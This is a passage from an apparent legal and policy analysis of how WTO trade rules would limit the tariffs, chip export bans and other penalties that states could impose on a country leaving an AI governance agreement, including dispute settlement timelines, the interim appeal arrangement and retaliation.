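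Article XXI(c) would protect only the measures that a binding Security Council decision required. An order to stop supplying AI chips would support the chip export ban but not an extra duty on L's textiles. If the Council only invited states to consider tariffs, they would probably have no obligation to impose them, and Article XXI(c) would then not apply.

The veto is the weakest point of relying on Security Council sanctions. A decision on sanctions needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. In May 2022, 13 members voted to tighten sanctions on North Korea, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution. If the United States or China left the AI agreement, it could veto sanctions against itself, and a smaller state could avoid sanctions if one permanent member were willing to veto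 them.

Even without a veto, the Council might not act on a withdrawal alone. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in January 2003, and the Council adopted wide-ranging sanctions in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. This suggests that L would be more likely to face Council sanctions in version 2, where it trains AI above the limit, than in version 1. The Council later undertook, in Resolution 1887, to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay. States drafting an AI agreement could seek a similar undertaking and require a departing state to notify the Council. That would lead to an early discussion but would not oblige states to restrict trade.

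### Waivers and authoritative interpretations

WTO members can permit almost any of the three penalties by waiving the obligations it would breach. Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement allows a waiver in exceptional circumstances. Members first have up to 90 days to reach consensus on the request. If they fail, three-quarters of all members can approve it.

Future Media News (2026) puts the membership at 166, so a waiver needs 125 votes. Abstentions and absences do not count toward that number, so 42 of them are enough to defeat the request. If Ethiopia and Uzbekistan both joined, a waiver would need 126 votes.

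In practice members look for consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) describes voting as the fallback when members cannot reach consensus. L would presumably attend and object. The participating states could insist on a vote, but many governments would be reluctant to set that precedent, even if they disapproved of L, because the same procedure might later be used against them. The rules could change, since decision-making was one of four subjects in the reform talks that the WTO (2026) described in October.

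In 1951 GATT's members declared that the United States and Czechoslovakia were free to suspend all their GATT obligations to each other. The two countries' relations had collapsed early in the Cold War, and Czechoslovakia did not want the suspension. This precedent shows that members can collectively release one government from its duties to another for political reasons, but GATT was then a much smaller organisation and its members voted more readily.

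A waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, its conditions and its end date. If it lasts for more than a year, members review it annually to check whether those circumstances still exist, and they can extend, change or end it. In version 2, L could use each review to present new inspection results and argue that the danger had passed. A state thinking of leaving would also know that the penalty might lapse, which makes a waiver a weaker deterrent than a permanent tariff.

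The time needed to get a waiver would also be a problem. India and South Africa asked for a waiver of intellectual property rules in October 2020 so that countries could produce more COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Members agreed on a narrower decision, limited to vaccines, in June 2022, 20 months later. If a training run takes a few months, a waiver that took that long would come too late.

The participating states would do better to request a general waiver when they conclude the AI agreement, before any state has left. Governments would then vote on a rule rather than on a particular country. The Kimberley waiver for conflict diamonds was general in this way, though it covered only one product. A waiver for bans on AI chips might attract broad support if the bans exempted states with equivalent safeguards. Most governments would be much less willing to approve a waiver for tariffs on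 all goods, especially if they had no plans to join the agreement.

An authoritative interpretation needs the same 125 votes as a waiver but has no automatic expiry date or annual review. Members could declare, for example, that a secret training run above an agreed limit may be an "emergency in international relations" if other states reasonably regard it as a military threat. That would guide panels without deciding every case in advance. The United States currently proposes using the same procedure to let the government invoking Article XXI decide the whole question itself.

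Members may not use an interpretation to undermine the rules on amendment, as the South Centre notes. A declaration that every withdrawal from an AI agreement is an emergency would look like an amendment, because it would apply regardless of the state of relations. Amending GATT would be even harder. Changes to Articles I and II, which the general tariff breaches, take effect only when every member accepts them, so L could block them by not accepting them.

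### Benefits that WTO law does not require

The participating states do not need an exception to withhold benefits that L has no right to receive. They can reserve such benefits for one another and stop providing them to a state that leaves. International lawyers call this kind of unfriendly but lawful response retorsion.

Research cooperation is probably the simplest example. Participating states could run a joint laboratory, exchange reports of dangerous AI behaviour and fund visiting researchers. WTO law gives L no general right to take part. But L would keep whatever it had learned before leaving, and cutting it off from safety research could make its AI more dangerous. Participating states would do better to withhold advanced technical help but keep warning L about serious faults.

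The participating states could also share technology voluntarily, such as chip designs or tools for monitoring data centres. The WTO's intellectual property treaty requires members to protect patents and trade secrets, but not to share them. It also commits developed members to encouraging technology transfer to the least-developed countries, so L would have a stronger claim if it belonged to that group. Companies own much of the valuable technology, and governments would have to persuade or pay them to share it. The participating states could not present the chip export ban as a refusal to share technology, because Article XI protects trade in the chips themselves.

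Government purchasing offers more economic leverage. GATT largely leaves governments free to choose what they buy for their own use, so a participating state could refuse to buy L's AI systems for its hospitals or tax offices. About 50 WTO members have accepted a separate agreement that opens many of their public contracts to one another. If L and the participating state both belong to it, the participating state can exclude L only from contracts that its own commitments do not cover. The freedom under GATT applies to purchasing rules but not to charges on the goods purchased, such as the Belgian levy of the early 1950s.

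Preferences in a free trade agreement could matter most to L's ordinary exporters. Suppose a participating state charges 3% on electric motors from most WTO members and nothing on those from L. If it ends the trade agreement after L leaves, the importer of a $1 million shipment owes $30,000. Under the general tariff, the importer would owe $280,000. Losing the preference is a much smaller loss, but it only returns L to the terms that other WTO members receive.

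The partners to a trade agreement could add a clause that makes AI safeguards a condition of continued preferences. The agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom has a similar clause on climate change, which lets either side suspend or terminate the agreement if the other does something that seriously defeats the purpose of the Paris Agreement.

Such a clause would work only where the partners already had a trade agreement with L or were willing to conclude one. GATT requires such an agreement to cover substantially all trade between its parties, so they could not offer preferences on AI products alone. Ending the agreement would also hurt the partners' own exporters, because L could restore its ordinary duties on their goods. The threat would be weakest for chips, because many members already import them duty-free from all other members.

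If L were a developing country, it might instead receive lower tariffs under a voluntary scheme that richer members run. Those members can end the scheme, but they have less freedom to exclude one country from it. In a 2004 case about extra EU preferences for countries fighting drug trafficking, the Appellate Body held that a member may distinguish between developing countries only in response to their different development needs. Leaving the AI agreement would not immediately change L's development needs much.

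## What happens when the departing state brings a WTO case

Suppose a participating state that buys $20 billion of goods a year from Country L imposes the general tariff, and L's sales there fall by a fifth, or $4 billion a year. L complains to the WTO that no exception covers the tariff. Even if L is right, it would probably wait more than three years before it could lawfully retaliate, and it would never recover the sales lost in the meantime. Against some states, it might not get a binding ruling at all.

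### From complaint to retaliation

L would have to bring a separate case against each state that imposed the tariff, as Qatar did in 2017 against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. L first requests confidential consultations with the other government. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, L can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for a panel. The other state can block the first request, but only a consensus of the Body's members, including L, can block the second.

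A current dispute over a tariff much like the one on L has reached this stage. The United States charges an additional 25% on all Brazilian products, with some exemptions, and a further 12.5% over allegations about forced labour. Consultations in September 2026 failed. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Brazil made its first request for a panel on 24 November and the United States objected.

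A panel normally has three members, none of them citizens of the countries in the dispute. If the two sides cannot agree on the panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The panel should circulate its report within nine months, but panels often take longer. Naidu records that in the Inflation Reduction Act case, China complained in March 2024, the WTO established the panel that September, and the report came out sixteen months later, on 30 January 2026.

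Once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a report against a state, that state gets a reasonable period to change its measure. If it does not, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the departing state can ask for permission to retaliate. The first two estimates in the table are based on the Inflation Reduction Act case, and the rest are rough guesses.

| Stage | Limit in the WTO's rules | Estimate for L's case |
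|---|---|---|
| Consultations and establishing a panel | 60 days of consultations, then at most two meetings | 6 months |
| Panel report | 9 months | 16 months |
| Appeal | 90 days | 3 months, if anyone can hear it |
| Period to comply | Normally no more than 15 months | 12 months |
| Settling the level of retaliation | 60 days after the period to comply | 5 months |

The total is 42 months, which is close to other estimates. Howse (2026) says in *The World Trade Organization After Trump* that a dispute can easily take three years if the parties use every step, and Maruyama and Wolff (2023) estimate three to five years in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*.

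### Why L would not recover its losses

In 42 months, L would lose $14 billion of sales. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the participating state would not have to refund the duties or compensate L's exporters. A panel cannot order a state to suspend a tariff while the case is under way. The state could therefore charge the tariff for three years, lose the case, and repeal the tariff on the last day allowed for compliance without owing L anything.

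The delay would matter even more for the chip export ban, because AI chips go out of date quickly. L could say that its case was urgent. That would shorten the consultations to 20 days and give the panel a target of three months, but the panel could miss that target. By the time L won, the ban might already have held back its AI industry for as long as the participating states needed.

An AI agreement could thus get several years of deterrence from a penalty that breaks WTO law. This may suit the states drafting the agreement, but L could do the same to them by cutting off a mineral they needed and keeping the restriction in place until their own case against L ended.

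### Appeals that nobody can hear

L's case might also stop at the appeal stage. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has none, so an appeal would postpone adoption of the panel report indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Without an adopted report, there is no deadline for complying and no right to retaliate.

The United States did this with the Inflation Reduction Act ruling. On 23 February 2026 it appealed to the Appellate Body, whose vacancies it had kept open. Naidu reports that at a meeting the next day it blocked a proposal by 130 members to fill them, for the 95th time in a row. With the appeal pending, American projects could keep claiming the tax credits that the panel had found unlawful. The tactic is no longer mainly American. Naidu counts more than thirty panel reports that governments have appealed in this way, and developing countries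 lodged more than half of these appeals.

By 24 November 2026 the proposal had the support of 132 members and had failed 102 times. The WTO reports that the United States again accused the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and referred to 56 examples it had given in October. The United States also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should work normally while members discuss reform. One idea under discussion would solve the problem by making panel reports final, with no right of appeal.

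An unadopted report can still be useful in negotiations. The panel in China's case against Türkiye over electric vehicles circulated its report in July 2026, and the two governments have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone its adoption while they seek a settlement. The latest postponement runs until 17 December. Türkiye has a reason to negotiate because it still has something to lose. A state that has already appealed into the void has much less reason to negotiate, although L could still publicise the panel's findings.

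### The interim appeal arrangement

Some WTO members have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body. Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration, and since 2020 the participants in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) have agreed to use it for appeals in disputes with one another. Arbitrators picked at random from a pool of ten hear the appeal. Their award binds the parties, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

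Cambodia joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The participants include the European Union and its member states, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Australia. The United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan are not among the participants who signed the March ministerial statement *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (WTO, 2026). Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope that the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025).

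If L has joined the arrangement, the value of a victory depends on which state it is suing.

| State that penalises L | In the arrangement? | What happens if L wins and the state appeals |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Arbitrators decide, and L can retaliate if China does not comply |
| Japan | Yes | The same |
| Netherlands | Yes, along with the EU | The same |
| United States, South Korea or Taiwan | No | The ruling is never adopted, unless the state agrees to arbitration for this case |

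Suppose China and the United States led the AI agreement, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, and imposed identical tariffs on L. L could obtain a binding award against China but not against the United States, so only China would have to drop its tariff or accept retaliation. Governments subject to binding rulings might reasonably object to bearing more of the risk, and some might refuse to adopt the tariff.

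The chip export ban would split the participating states in a similar way. L could get a binding ruling against only two of the five places on which Belfield's chip ban relies, Japan and the Netherlands. Both make equipment that chipmakers would find very hard to replace, so these rulings could be useful to L. But L would still be unable to buy finished chips from American, Taiwanese or South Korean companies.

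If the departing state stayed outside the interim appeal arrangement (MPIA), any participating state that lost a case to it could block the panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The departing state could do the same if it lost a case to one of them. Joining is probably still better for a small exporter, which has more to gain from binding rulings than from the freedom to ignore them.

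### How much L could retaliate

Any retaliation the WTO authorises must be equivalent to the harm. If the tariff cuts L's exports to a state by $4 billion a year, L may restrict roughly $4 billion a year of that state's trade.

The $4 billion refers to lost trade, not the duties L collects. L could put a duty on the state's cars and wine high enough to stop $4 billion of sales, or a lower duty on more goods that reduced total sales by the same amount. The rules count all goods as a single sector, so L could respond to a tariff on its textiles with a duty on cars. If restricting goods would not be practicable or effective, L could ask to suspend its obligations on services or intellectual property instead. An arbitrator would settle any dispute about the amount, and L would have to stop retaliating once the state removed its tariff.

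Because the retaliation cannot exceed the harm, it works more like a price than a punishment. A state that thought the tariff was holding the AI agreement together might decide that keeping the tariff was worth $4 billion a year. The European Union made a similar choice in two early WTO disputes, over its banana imports and its ban on hormone-treated beef. Howse notes that it accepted the authority of the rulings but put up with sanctions for years rather than comply.

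L might be unable to retaliate by the full amount allowed. If it bought only $3 billion of goods a year from the state, stopping all of these purchases could still fall short of that amount. Some of the goods would probably be medicines or machinery that L needed. Antigua and Barbuda had this problem after it won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling. An arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of intellectual property obligations, which was far too little to change American policy.

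The harm from the chip export ban would be harder to calculate, because L would lose imports rather than exports. An arbitrator might start with the value of the chips the exporting state would otherwise have sold to L, say $2 billion a year. L would argue that its companies had lost much more because they could not train AI without the chips. The exporting state would reply that nobody could know what those companies would have earned.

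### Claims for lost benefits when no rule was broken

L might lose its main case. In version 3, where it is in a military confrontation with a participating state, a panel could well find that the security exception covers the tariff. L could still bring a non-violation complaint under Article XXIII of GATT, claiming that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it was entitled to expect. For example, if a state had promised to charge no more than 5% on electric motors, L could argue that the extra 25 percentage points had made the promise worthless.

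The drafters of the 1940s expected such claims in security cases. Maruyama and Wolff cite a working party report of January 1948, which said that a security measure could be entirely consistent with the planned charter and still deprive other members of their benefits. The report said those members should then be able to complain about the loss, though not about a violation. In January 2023 the United States called such a complaint the appropriate remedy for members hurt by its own security measures.

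A non-violation complaint has a weaker remedy than an ordinary one. The departing state would have to justify its claim in detail, and even if it won, the state that imposed the tariff would not have to withdraw it. The panel would recommend a mutually satisfactory adjustment, such as lower duties on other products. An arbitrator could calculate the loss and suggest how to make up for it, but the suggestions would not be binding.

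L would also have to show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the tariff promise. L would have a fair argument, since most tariff promises date from long before anyone proposed an AI agreement. The participating states could answer that every member knew about the security exception when it signed GATT. The chip export ban would be harder to challenge on this basis, because members have mostly made promises about import duties, and L might struggle to identify a promise that the ban had undermined.

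Complaints over lost benefits are rare, and the best-known one involving security ended badly for the complainant. In 1986, the GATT panel on the American embargo of Nicaragua could consider lost benefits, but it observed that permission to retaliate would not help Nicaragua because the embargo had already ended trade between the two countries. A state can also block a ruling on lost benefits, like any other ruling, by appealing it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals.

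### Immediate rebalancing in place of review

Maruyama and Wolff, who both served as general counsel to the US Trade Representative, propose a faster remedy based on the same idea. No panel would examine whether the security exception applied. In return, members that lost trade could quickly withdraw concessions of equal value, which trade lawyers call rebalancing.

There are two proposed procedures for settling compensation over a trade measure. In the first, the Director-General would immediately appoint a panel, which would have 60 days to make a preliminary finding on how much trade the injured member had lost because of the measure. The two sides would then negotiate compensation, and if they failed, the injured member could retaliate up to that amount. The second would follow GATT's existing procedure for changing a bound tariff. If the two governments didn't agree on compensation within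 about 60 days, the injured member could retaliate without anyone's permission. The state that imposed the measure could go to the WTO only to argue that the retaliation was excessive. Willing members could adopt either procedure among themselves without amending any treaty, much as they did with the interim appeal arrangement.

L could restrict $4 billion of trade after about two months, instead of about 42 months under the ordinary procedure. It would give up the chance of a ruling that the tariff was unlawful, but it has little prospect of a binding ruling against the United States anyway. The participating states would no longer have to prove an emergency in international relations. Even in version 1, where L keeps every safeguard, they could impose the tariff if they were willing to accept L's restrictions on their trade.

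Like the United States, Maruyama and Wolff expect governments to ignore panels that rule against them on security. They also criticise the incentive, visible in the Hong Kong ruling, to escalate a quarrel and so qualify for the exception. An automatic cost for invoking the exception would remove that incentive and discourage governments from using security as a pretext.

One objection is that the system would make security claims respectable, so governments would make more of them. Maruyama and Wolff reply that governments already have every incentive to make such claims and currently face no consequences for it through the WTO. Their reply is persuasive for claims against large trading partners, but much less so for claims against small ones, whose retaliation would have little effect. If L bought $500 million of goods a year from the United States, it could use little of its right to rebalance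 $4 billion. Naidu similarly criticizes the American proposal for unreviewable security claims, arguing that it would protect only members powerful enough to use it.

Rebalancing would also expose genuine security measures to the same retaliation as sham ones. In version 3, a state that limited trade with L during a military confrontation would have to let L retaliate, although the security exception now protects such a state from retaliation. Other participating states that supported the threatened state would face retaliation too, and some of them might care a great deal about tariffs, even if the two sides in a real confrontation would not.

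A practical obstacle is that the United States has dropped the offer of compensation from its own proposal on the security exception.

### Whether WTO law still restrains governments

There is a good case that powerful states already disregard WTO law. The American tariffs of 2025 exceeded bound rates and set different rates for different countries, in breach of GATT's two most basic rules on tariffs. After the United States lost China's case against the Inflation Reduction Act, USTR (2026) said the ruling showed that existing WTO rules were inadequate, and promised to "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs". The United States did end one of the challenged tax credits, for clean vehicles, but it did so several months before the panel ruled, because Congress and the president had changed.

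Domestic law restrained the tariffs more than WTO law did. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers statute did not authorise the many tariffs imposed under it. The administration then turned to other statutes, including the one it has used against Brazil.

The opposite view is that breaking the rules still harms the state that does it, because other governments retaliate, copy the breach or stop trusting that state. The evidence for retaliation is weak. Some governments did respond to the American tariffs outside the WTO's procedures, but Howse finds that the overall response was modest. Most governments probably decided that a trade war with the United States would hurt them more than the tariffs did. If the United States imposed a tariff on L, it could expect L to reach the same conclusion.

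Copying has also been limited, which in this case supports the view that the law still matters. American goods imports are only about a tenth of world trade, and the other members have mostly continued to apply their ordinary tariffs to one another. Fear of Washington cannot explain that, but self-interest may explain much of it, since exporters who lose American customers need other markets to stay open. One exception came in July 2025, when Canada announced tighter limits on steel from other countries because it expected steel shut out of the United States to arrive in Canada instead. The spread of appeals into the void is a clearer example of governments copying a breach.

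Even the United States still seems to see value in justifying its trade measures under WTO law. When it imposed a 10% surcharge on almost all imports in February 2026, it notified the WTO and invoked GATT's exception for balance-of-payments problems. Naidu doubts that the exception applies, because foreign investors were comfortably financing the American deficit.

Howse argues that the WTO has never worked as its admirers describe. In the 1950s the United States obtained a waiver for its farm policies by threatening to leave GATT, and the system survived. Most of the studies Howse cites do not find that members comply more under the WTO's binding procedure than they did under GATT, when a defendant could veto a panel. On this view, the American tariffs are a serious shock but not the end of the system. One response would be to legalise them afterwards by renegotiating tariffs and granting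 waivers. Howse concedes that this would reward lawbreaking, but thinks that earlier compromises with powerful members did too.

That account convincingly explains why the WTO survives, but it should not reassure L much, because an organisation can survive for decades without protecting a particular member. WTO law would probably restrain some of L's opponents more than others. Japan or the European Union would take a likely defeat seriously, because both have accepted binding appeals and depend on other governments keeping their tariff promises. The United States would respond mainly to its own courts, domestic prices and which measures its allies were willing to join.

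The participating states would have a further reason to care about their reputation, because they would be asking other governments to join an AI agreement, limit a valuable technology and trust that everyone else would do the same. If they openly broke their WTO promises to punish L, those governments could fairly question whether the participating states would keep their promises under the AI agreement.
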